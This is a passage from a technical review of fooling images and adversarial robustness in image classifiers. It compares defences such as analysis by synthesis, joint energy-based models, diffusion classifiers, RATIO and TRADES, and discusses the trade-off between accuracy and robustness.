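| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The correction works very well on simple images and much less well on photographs of other objects. Even the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 is too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared the outliers with the photographs used in training. By the same measure, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not outliers, scored 61.8%. The score handles both blank images and noise, which is encouraging for fooling images. But the test used fixed sets of images, and an attacker could look for patterns that the model predicts well but the compressor compresses poorly.

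Other corrections change the model. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) links the problem to the choice of prior, the distribution a model assumes for its codes. It also discusses outlier exposure, which can train a generative model to give outliers a lower likelihood. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a different test worked well with existing models, and argues that the failures don't necessarily mean the models' densities are wrong. This is a fair defence, but a designer who rejects images by likelihood alone will still accept some outliers.

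### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier with fooling images in mind. Their design, analysis by synthesis (ABS), checks how well a model of each digit can reproduce the input. It trains ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each has a decoder G_y that turns a short code z into an image of digit y. To classify an image x, ABS looks for the code that explains it best:

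ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − D(z) ] + C

D(z) penalises unusual codes, and C is a constant. An autoencoder normally has a second network that estimates the code, but an attacker could fool that network too, so ABS searches for the code directly. It tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

Schott and colleagues then dealt with the problem in Bayes' rule by adding a constant η to the evidence for every class:

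p(y|x) = ( exp(α·ℓ_y) + η ) / Σ_c ( exp(α·ℓ_c) + η )

If the evidence exp(α·ℓ) is 1 for one digit and nearly 0 for the other nine, the confidence with η = 0.0125 is 90%. If the highest evidence value falls to 0.01, the confidence falls to 17%, whereas ordinary normalisation would leave it close to 100%. The formula is the same as CCU's, with the constant 10η in place of the outlier density.

A fooling image can get high confidence from ABS only if it lies close to an image that one of the decoders can produce. ABS resembles an RBF network in this way, except that its stored points form a continuous range of digits instead of a list of examples. This constraint doesn't rule out fooling images, because some codes may decode to shapes that nobody would read as a digit. When Schott and colleagues added the same constant, η, to an ordinary network, it did not help against unrecognisable images.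 This makes sense because an ordinary network's logits can be large far from the data, and η then makes no difference.

The fooling test used gradient ascent, starting from random noise, to search for images that a model would classify as a chosen digit with 90% confidence. The search produced unrecognisable images for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, but found no unrecognisable image that ABS classified with high confidence.

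The 90% threshold makes this less impressive. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on real test digits was 90%, so half of the real digits would fail the same threshold. That limits accuracy to at most about 50%, a much larger drop than with COOL or Spigler's autoencoder on MNIST. A fair test would use a threshold that most digits pass. The published examples also cover only one digit, the "1". Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of ABS prevents an attacker from computing its gradients, which may give it an unfair advantage.

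They tested adversarial examples much more thoroughly and kept the best result from many attacks. One attack, designed for ABS, moves an image step by step towards the best reconstruction from another class. Binary ABS is a variant that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The last three rows give robust accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
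| Clean accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Up to 12 pixels changed | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS does badly in the third test because it measures Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by 8.4 units, more than five times the limit in the second test. Many of the adversarial examples that fooled ABS also looked ambiguous to people, somewhere between the original digit and the new one.

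ABS needs much more computation than an ordinary network, which classifies an image in a single pass. For each image, ABS compares 80,000 decoded codes and takes 500 gradient steps. Decoding the random codes once and reusing them would save some of this work. ImageNet would need 1,000 autoencoders, one for each class. Accuracy is an even bigger obstacle, since a preliminary version reached only 54% on CIFAR-10.

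### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, found a way to get p(x) from an ordinary classifier. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) treats each logit z_y(x) as an unnormalised log-density:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z
p(x) = [ exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x)) ] / Z

Nobody can compute the constant Z in practice, but comparing p(x) for two images doesn't require it. Dividing the first line by the second gives the usual softmax. The energy score is based on the same p(x), but JEM trains the network to make it a density.

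Training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is the ordinary classification loss. For the second, the network raises p(x) on real photographs and lowers it on images drawn from its own current distribution. It produces those images by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly moves an image towards higher density and adds a little noise:

x ← x + (α/2) · ∇log p(x) + noise

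Each round of training takes 20 such steps. They usually continue from an image saved in an earlier round, but 5% of the time they start again from uniform noise, so a typical chain runs for about 400 steps. Like ACET, JEM searches for images that the network wrongly accepts and trains against them. JEM's search is longer and isn't confined to a perturbation ball. It also lowers the density of the images it finds, rather than the classifier's confidence in them as ACET does.

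The AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 show this difference. The last column uses the slope of log p(x), which should be large at an isolated peak of density and small among typical images.

| Outliers | Ordinary network, confidence | JEM, confidence | JEM, p(x) | JEM, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93% | 89% | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| CelebA (faces) | 62% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
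| Uniform noise | 97% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Constant image | 99% | 84% | 51% | 75% |

JEM's p(x) perfectly separates uniform noise from real photographs, but its confidence does worse than chance because, more often than not, JEM assigned higher confidence to noise than to a real photograph. This is the problem with Bayes' rule again. On the other outliers in the table, p(x) does worse than confidence, and on a constant image p(x) is no better than guessing. A designer could reject an image that fails either check, but Grathwohl and colleagues didn't test this combination.

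Their fooling test started from noise and altered it until the model gave "car" a probability above 90%. With an ordinary network, the result was still unstructured noise. With an adversarially trained network, it had some structure, and with JEM, it contained recognisable parts of cars. The second result is consistent with *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019), which generates pictures by raising an adversarially trained network's class scores.

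That seems to conflict with JEM's high confidence on static, but static probably scores high for some other class, and the search tried only "car". Cars were also an unusual choice for this model. The 100 generated images with the highest p(x) were all cars, while images from short chains, which had started as noise more recently, almost always looked like frogs. Searching for all ten classes would have been much more informative.

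An attacker trying to pass both checks can raise a single logit, z_y(x), because the sum of the two scores, log p(x) + log p(y|x), equals that logit minus a constant. Grathwohl and colleagues used nearly this procedure, with added noise, to generate training images in one version of JEM, and the results looked better to people than those from the standard sampler. This is a good sign, but they had trained the network against the same procedure, so a different search might still find static that passes. Experiments in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* also suggest that the densities of energy-based models can be inaccurate on outliers.

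### The cost of JEM

JEM's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet. Most of the loss came from removing batch normalisation, which alone lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 93.6%. Grathwohl and colleagues later trained such models with batch normalisation, so energy-based training itself may lower accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-100, JEM scored 72.2% and the matching ordinary network 74.2%. Other models that both classify and generate scored only 49.1% to 70.3% on CIFAR-10.

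In PGD attacks on 300 photographs, JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary network, though often less robust than an adversarially trained one. Running a few SGLD steps on each image before classifying it made JEM more robust still. Grathwohl and colleagues let the attacker follow gradients through those steps and average over their randomness. PGD was also stronger than attacks that used no gradients, so JEM's robustness probably doesn't come from hiding gradients from the attacker.

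Classifying an image takes one pass, but training is slow. Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so 20 of them make training roughly 20 times slower. Training also diverged regularly, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with different settings. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the same objective and introduces training procedures to improve accuracy, stability and speed. Researchers still use the approach. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies JEMs as generative classifiers and describes how SGLD can move an arbitrary input towards images that are likely under the model.

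Combining JEM with adversarial training would be a natural step. As Grathwohl and colleagues point out, both methods use gradients to find an image that strongly activates some output, then adjust the weights to weaken that response. A combined network could learn to assign low density to static and to keep its labels stable near photographs. But neither training goal provides low confidence on static or a rule for rejecting images by density, and the network would also need one of these.

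### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and many such models take a class label as a hint. A diffusion classifier uses this to choose a label. It adds known noise e to the input, asks the model to predict that noise under each label in turn, and picks the label with the smallest error:

ℓ_y(x) = − average over noise levels t and noise samples e of [ w_t · ‖e − ê(x_t, t, y)‖² ]

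Here x_t is the noisy image, ê is the model's prediction, and w_t is the weight for noise level t. With suitable weights, ℓ_y(x) approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y), up to a constant. The method is therefore related to analysis by synthesis, but it uses one shared denoiser instead of a separate autoencoder for each class.

A classifier built from a denoising model has the same problem with Bayes' rule. Suppose the total denoising error on a photograph is 10 under one label and 20 under each of the other nine. Applying softmax to the negative errors gives 99.96% confidence. Static with an error of 490 under one label and 500 under each of the others gets the same confidence, although the model denoises it badly under every label. To reject the static, the classifier would also need to check the size of the smallest error.

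Even that check could fail on simple images, because a nearly blank canvas should be easy to denoise under any label and so may have a lower error than a photograph. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* extends the earlier work on misleading likelihoods to diffusion models, using the likelihood of a single denoising step. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* reports evidence for its explanation in both flows and diffusion models. A SPOOF-style search from a black canvas would therefore be a more demanding test than one starting from static.

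The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a basic version needs 1,000 passes through the denoiser to classify an image into one of ten classes, and 100,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. This slows down both attacks and ordinary use. An evolutionary search that makes 50,000 queries for each ImageNet class, as the longest searches on AlexNet did, would need five billion passes per class. If a smaller search fails, that might show only that the attacker ran out of computing time.

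## Adversarial training and recognisable high-confidence images

The defences so far are meant to keep confidence low on images that show nothing recognisable. Another option is to let a search reach high confidence but train the network so that the resulting image looks like the class. A search for "cat" would then produce a picture of a cat, which would not be a fooling image. According to *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), a robust network should do one or the other when an attacker optimises noise towards a class. Three state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 networks tested in that paper did neither. They gave 100% confidence to unrecognisable noise, although a few of the "ship" images had some extra blue near the corners.

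### Training against the worst small change

The usual way to get recognisable images is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) framed as a min–max problem. Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise

average over training images of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

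Here Δ is a set of small perturbations, such as all those with Euclidean length at most ε. At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation in Δ that raises the loss most, and the network trains on the perturbed image with its original label. ACET does much the same around noise images, which have no correct label.

A toy example shows why this should affect fooling images. Suppose two patterns help to tell cats from dogs. The shape of the ears moves an image 2 units in one direction for cats and the opposite direction for dogs, and gives the right answer 90% of the time. A faint texture moves the image by only 0.1 units but gives the right answer 99% of the time. Ordinary training favours the texture. But an attacker who can move the image by 0.5 units can reverse the effect of the texture, while the effect of the ears only falls from 2 units to 1.5. Adversarial training therefore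 has to rely on the ears, and the network loses some accuracy.

Gradient ascent now produces very different images. Because the texture is so faint, a simple logistic classifier that relies on it needs a steep slope, and 0.2 units of texture are enough for 99.99% confidence. An adversarially trained classifier that relies on the ears needs about 8.8 units of ear for the same confidence, more than four times as much as a real cat has, so the image has very obvious ears.

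According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its accuracy or loss, so the gradients don't have to mean anything. Adversarial training removes much of this freedom because its loss includes an attack that follows the gradients. Researchers say that robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that changes that raise a class's score tend to look like that class to a person. In a CIFAR-10 example from *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021), the adversarially trained network's image gradually came to look like the target class as the attack on a photograph of a bird grew, while the ordinary network's image still looked like a noisy bird.

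However, the objective covers only small balls around training photographs, so it does not require the gradients to stay meaningful far from the data, such as around static.

### Pictures from a single classifier

Santurkar and colleagues used these gradients to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian to the training photographs of each class and drew a random starting image from it. They then used PGD to raise the class's score within a fixed distance of that image. The classifier was a standard ResNet-50 trained adversarially, and they used no separate image generator.

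On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, they scored 7.5, compared with 9.2 for BigGAN and 11.2 for real photographs. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, the ImageNet images did much worse than BigGAN's, scoring 36.0 against 7.4. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a network can apparently learn what many classes look like without being very good at telling them apart.

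The high Inception Score is weak evidence that the images are recognisable. The score rises when another classifier labels images confidently, so fooling images that work on several networks would also score well. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which are known to transfer between networks, and suggest this as a reason for the gap between the two measures. Neither score measures how often people would recognise the images. The published samples are stronger evidence, because they look realistic and the researchers picked them at random.

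The starting images also helped because they were drawn from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of one class, so they already had that class's typical colours and layout. The search therefore began much closer to a plausible picture than the 2014 attacks did when they started from static.

Robust networks can also learn the wrong features. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, using adversarial perturbations that limited how much any pixel could change. The classifier relied on the background instead of the animals, so a search for an image it would label "zebra" could produce a convincing patch of landscape with no zebra in it.

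### Adding outliers with RATIO

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found that adversarial training on the known classes alone leaves networks overconfident on outliers. One publicly released robust network for CIFAR-10 separated photographs from uniform noise with an AUROC of 46.1%. When a photograph was compared with a noise image, the network had higher confidence in the noise more often than not, even though the noise had not been optimised to fool it. A robust network that Augustin and colleagues trained with stronger data augmentation scored 83.2%, still below the 95.0% of an ordinary network.

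Their method, RATIO, is a Euclidean version of ALOE. It trains on both worst-case photographs and worst-case outliers, with a uniform target for the outliers. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. The radius was 1 around outliers and 0.25 or 0.5 around training photographs. The table gives the radius for photographs in brackets.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Confidence on outliers | AUROC | AUROC, outliers attacked |
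|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training (0.25) | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial training (0.5) | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| RATIO (0.5) | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

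Robust accuracy is measured under perturbations of up to 0.5. The confidence column gives the average confidence on outliers before any attack, and the last column gives results when an attacker can move each outlier by up to 1. The outliers came from six sets, including two kinds of noise, that the networks had not seen in training.

The two methods with a radius of 0.25 make the fairest comparison. Adding outliers lowered clean accuracy by half a point, raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points and doubled the AUROC under attack. Augustin and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant patterns in outliers also helps the network ignore them in photographs. RATIO was also easier to train than ACET, which failed on CIFAR-100 in every attempt.

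RATIO also did well on noise, which matters most for fooling images. Its AUROC on attacked uniform noise was 99.8% with the smaller radius, compared with 67.8% for adversarial training alone. On attacked smoothed noise, the figures were 89.4% and 38.8%. (An energy-based model, JEM, scored 2.5% and 16.5%.)

RATIO's results varied with the training dataset. On SVHN, RATIO with a radius of 0.25 had 96.8% clean accuracy, half a point below an ordinary network, and an AUROC of 97.5% on attacked outliers. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%, and the AUROC under attack was only 54.5%. On nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, RATIO with larger radii lost about a point of clean accuracy, and its AUROC ranged from 86.5% to 99.9% across five sets of attacked outliers.

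Augustin and colleagues then allowed attackers to make larger changes to the images, up to a distance of 3 on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training alone, confidence rose long before anything recognisable appeared. With RATIO, it usually rose gradually as features of the class emerged, as a defender would want. There were exceptions. For one CIFAR-10 outlier, RATIO's confidence rose to 100% without any interpretable features. On CIFAR-100, a RATIO network was fully confident that an altered painting was a squirrel, although the image showed hardly any sign of one. Attacks on the larger ImageNet pictures sometimes reached very high confidence by laying a barely visible, transparent object over the original scene.

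Another search, for "fish", produced a recognisable but mislabelled image of a person, because anglers often appear with their catch in the training photographs.

These failures lie within a distance of 3 from an outlier. That is small compared with the roughly 23 units between two typical images of uniform noise at this size, so the experiment did not test most of image space. Augustin and colleagues judged the images by eye, and they call the failures rare on some datasets but give no rate.

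### Images that match a photograph inside the network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked people to identify images that a network could barely distinguish from photographs. They recorded a network's activations A at one layer for a photograph, started again from white noise and took 24,000 gradient steps to minimise

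‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the activations for the changing image. They call the result a model metamer, after physically different colours that look the same to people. If a metamer matches a photograph at one layer, it also matches at every later layer, so the network gives it nearly the same logits and confidence. An unrecognisable metamer of a confidently classified photograph is therefore a fooling image.

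Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than the activations of two random training images matched each other, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same class. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. On the original photographs, they did at least as well as people in an earlier laboratory test, who got 89% right.

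For ordinary ImageNet networks, people usually recognised metamers from early layers, which still looked much like the photographs. Recognition fell layer by layer and was near chance at the last layers, where many of the images resembled noise. All ten standard networks showed this pattern, including five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from the last layers were no easier to recognise when networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture.

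This result is a problem for rejection scores that depend only on a network's activations, such as energy or distance to a class mean. The LOTS attack on OpenMax did not establish how closely static could match a photograph's logits. Feather's metamers started from noise, and their activations typically had correlations close to 1 with those of the photograph, so these scores would be almost the same for both. Networks such as DUQ and SNGP, which limit how similar the activations of different inputs can become, might be harder to match in this way, but the study did not include them.

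Adversarial training made networks' metamers considerably easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks, based on ResNet50 and AlexNet, and the improvement over the ordinary versions was significant for all five. Training with random perturbations of the same size had no such benefit. Penalising rough, noisy images during the search also made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, but not as much as adversarial training did.

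Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still much less recognisable than photographs, and many were unrecognisable. Choosing from 16 categories also inflates the scores, because people can pick the right category for a badly distorted image that they couldn't identify without the list.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.73, but most of this was due to the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified AlexNets were similarly robust to adversarial examples, and both resisted fooling images better than the original. However, one had much more recognisable metamers than the other, mainly in the middle layers.

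*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found a similar benefit using a gradient-free search for images that a network treats as equivalent. People classified the images found for a robust ResNet50 more accurately than those found for the ordinary version. The benefit of adversarial training therefore doesn't seem limited to one search method.

Metamers may be less recognisable than Santurkar's pictures because the two searches have different goals. Santurkar's search raises a class's score, so it keeps adding whatever the network associates with that class. The metamer search matches a photograph's activations, which requires only the right amount of each feature and can leave everything else as noise.

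### Searches that pit two networks against each other

If gradient ascent on a robust network ends in a recognisable cat, the easiest route to high confidence passes through cat features. There may be other routes, and an attacker can look for them by penalising images that resemble cats. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did something close to this, although they wanted to compare networks with human vision. They started from uniform noise and searched for images that network A assigned to class a and network B to class b, by maximising

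min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

They kept images that scored at least 0.75. Each class had its own sigmoid output, so the networks could have rejected every class. An obvious example of class a is less likely to satisfy the search, because the second network, B, would probably recognise it too.

On MNIST, pairs of ordinary classifiers confidently assigned different digits to the same images, which meant nothing to people. Even a network trained on many images without digits did this, which is further evidence that such training doesn't generalise to images found by search. When one network in a pair was adversarially trained with Euclidean perturbations, the images showed traces of the digit that network assigned. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of robust networks often produced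 images that people could not recognise.

So recognisable images from one search do not show that a robust network gives high confidence only to recognisable images. Schott and colleagues had also used plain gradient ascent on MNIST to produce unrecognisable images for an adversarially trained network. The threshold of 0.75 is well below the 99% that the original fooling attacks often reached, so Golan's images are weaker examples in that respect.

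The robust networks' classes were easier to see on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Golan and colleagues also asked people to rate how likely each class was to be present. Unlike the earlier studies of CPPN images, they let people answer zero for every class. The robust networks predicted these ratings better than ordinary ones did, but no network predicted them as well as other people's ratings did.

Reznik and colleagues moved this test to ImageNet, using four robust classifiers with clean accuracies between 71.0% and 79.7%. They searched among the images that BigGAN can produce to get pictures with object-like forms instead of static. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not make it fail. It produced 1,008 images on which two classifiers disagreed. For each image, ten people chose between the two classifiers' labels.

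Each classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made to target it. People agreed with the majority of other viewers about 86% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so every choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over all classifiers had to be 50%. The figures near 50% show that no robust classifier was clearly closer to people than the others, and that each could be wrong about images on which people agreed. They do not measure how often robust classifiers are wrong in general.

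The results of 17 other robust classifiers on the same images are a better guide to that, because the images were not made to target them. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Their agreement with people was not significantly related to clean accuracy, robust accuracy or network size.

The images show that a robust classifier can score the wrong class above the right one even when the search stays close to natural pictures. Searches that can also use static have more freedom, so there is little reason to expect robust classifiers to do better against them. The images are not strictly fooling images, however, because they contain object-like forms and people had to choose one of two labels.

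Adversarial training usually covers small changes spread over many pixels, so changes to a few pixels are another likely weak point. In Schott's tests on MNIST, an adversarially trained network did even worse than an ordinary one against attacks that changed a few pixels. The SPOOF attack of Gupta and colleagues, which makes large changes to a small part of a black canvas, still fooled networks retrained on fooling images and needed only slightly more queries. A SPOOF-style search may therefore also fool robust networks, and people would be unlikely to recognise anything in its nearly empty images.

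## What robustness costs in accuracy

Networks can lose much less accuracy when trained to resist fooling images than when trained to resist adversarial examples. Resisting fooling images requires low confidence on inputs that belong to no class, and ACET and ProoD achieved this with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training, which keeps labels stable when photographs are slightly altered, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 5 points in the RATIO comparison, and the loss can be much larger on ImageNet.

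### Low confidence on outliers need not cost accuracy

Clean accuracy depends only on how a network classifies real images, so changing how it responds to static affects accuracy only if the change also affects photographs. A network can treat static and photographs differently when they are far apart. Suppose a ten-class network is 95% confident about both a photograph and an image of static, and a ProoD-style detector rates the photograph 99% likely to be real and the static 1%. The combined confidence is 94% for the photograph and 11% for the static.

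The detector has more trouble with unusual photographs. If it rates one only 50% likely to be real, the combined confidence falls to 52.5%. The label doesn't change, so clean accuracy stays the same, but a 90% threshold would discard the answer. This could explain why COOL and Spigler's autoencoder lost about 24 points of thresholded accuracy on Fashion-MNIST while clean accuracy barely changed.

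Adversarially trained networks have this problem even without a detector. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust CIFAR-10 networks are only 60–70% confident on the photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. If the average is 65%, a 90% confidence threshold would discard at least 31% of the correct answers. A designer could lower the threshold, or raise every confidence by dividing the logits by a constant below 1. Either change also lets more outliers through, so it helps only if the network is even less confident on fooling images.

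The two demands are separate in principle, but Salvatore and colleagues found a link in practice. For each class, they started from uniform noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, they estimated about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy. They propose that if the images a network classifies as "cat" spread through almost every direction, any photograph of a dog will be close to one of them.

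The figure of 3,060 mainly shows that confident images lie close to arbitrary static, which is the fooling problem itself. The searches began from noise that already varied in every direction, so a search that barely changes the noise will produce a high figure. The correlation also doesn't prove that removing fooling images would make a network robust. The RATIO comparison gives that idea some support, because ACET gained robust accuracy even though its training attacked only outliers.

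### The argument that robustness conflicts with accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the cost of stable labels may be unavoidable. They constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- one fairly reliable feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise
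- d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Because x₁ alone is right only 95% of the time, a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

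An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, can shift each weak feature against the label and turn its mean from 0.03 into −0.03. The average of these features then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same shift moves x₁ from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

Combining the features differently doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose an attacker takes an input with label +1 and x₁ = +1 and flips its weak features. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 whose x₁ is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to answer −1 on these unaltered inputs, which make up 5% of the data, so it also wrongly answers −1 on the attacked ones.

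The numbers follow from this. If the classifier has a clean error of δ, it can be wrong on at most a share δ/0.05 of the inputs with a misleading x₁. That share also limits how often it can be right on attacked inputs with a correct x₁, which are 95% of the total. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data would not change these limits, because they come from the task.

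Experiments on real images gave this some support. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on the full datasets, though it could improve accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations fooled the more accurate ones. According to its fitted formula, the perturbation needed to fool a network shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The networks also differed in architecture, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself made them fragile.

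The constructed task also shows only that robustness and accuracy can conflict. The same conflict arises with photographs only if networks need many faint signals for their last few percentage points of accuracy, and if a permitted perturbation is large enough to reverse those signals. Carter's scattered pixels suggest that CIFAR-10 contains useful signals that people can't see, but not that an accurate classifier has to use them.

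### Choosing a balance with TRADES

Whether or not the conflict is unavoidable, a designer using current methods has to decide how much accuracy to give up. TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes this choice explicit by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified:

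robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary with another class, so an attacker can push them across it.

A simple example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into short segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't make it worse, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

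TRADES trains a network to minimise

average over training images of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first loss compares the network's output f(x) with the correct label y. The other compares its outputs on the original and the perturbed image, so it rewards consistency whether or not the answer is right. A larger weight 1/λ gives more importance to consistency. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and perturbations of 0.031 (about 8/255), Zhang and colleagues measured:

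| Weight on consistency (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it again to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, an easier task, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

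A larger network improved both clean and robust accuracy. A Wide ResNet trained with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. The same design with ordinary training scored 95.3% on clean images, so robust training still lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

### The reply that real classes are far enough apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the images. They measured how close images of different classes get to each other, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value.

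| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Usual perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the usual perturbation radius, so balls of that radius around images of different classes don't overlap.

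If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists. For each class i, it computes

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r

and chooses the class with the smallest value. For an unaltered photograph of a cat, the "cat" value is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the photograph by r changes each value by at most 1, so "cat" is still at most 1 and the others are still at least 1. No perturbation smaller than r can change the answer.

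The theorem is about labels, but the same construction could also reject fooling images. A real photograph, even after being altered by up to r, always has a value of at most 1 for its own class. The classifier could therefore reject every input whose smallest value is above 1 without rejecting any such photograph. It would reject any static that differs from every possible photograph by more than r in at least one pixel. In principle, then, one classifier can label altered photographs correctly and reject fooling images without losing accuracy.

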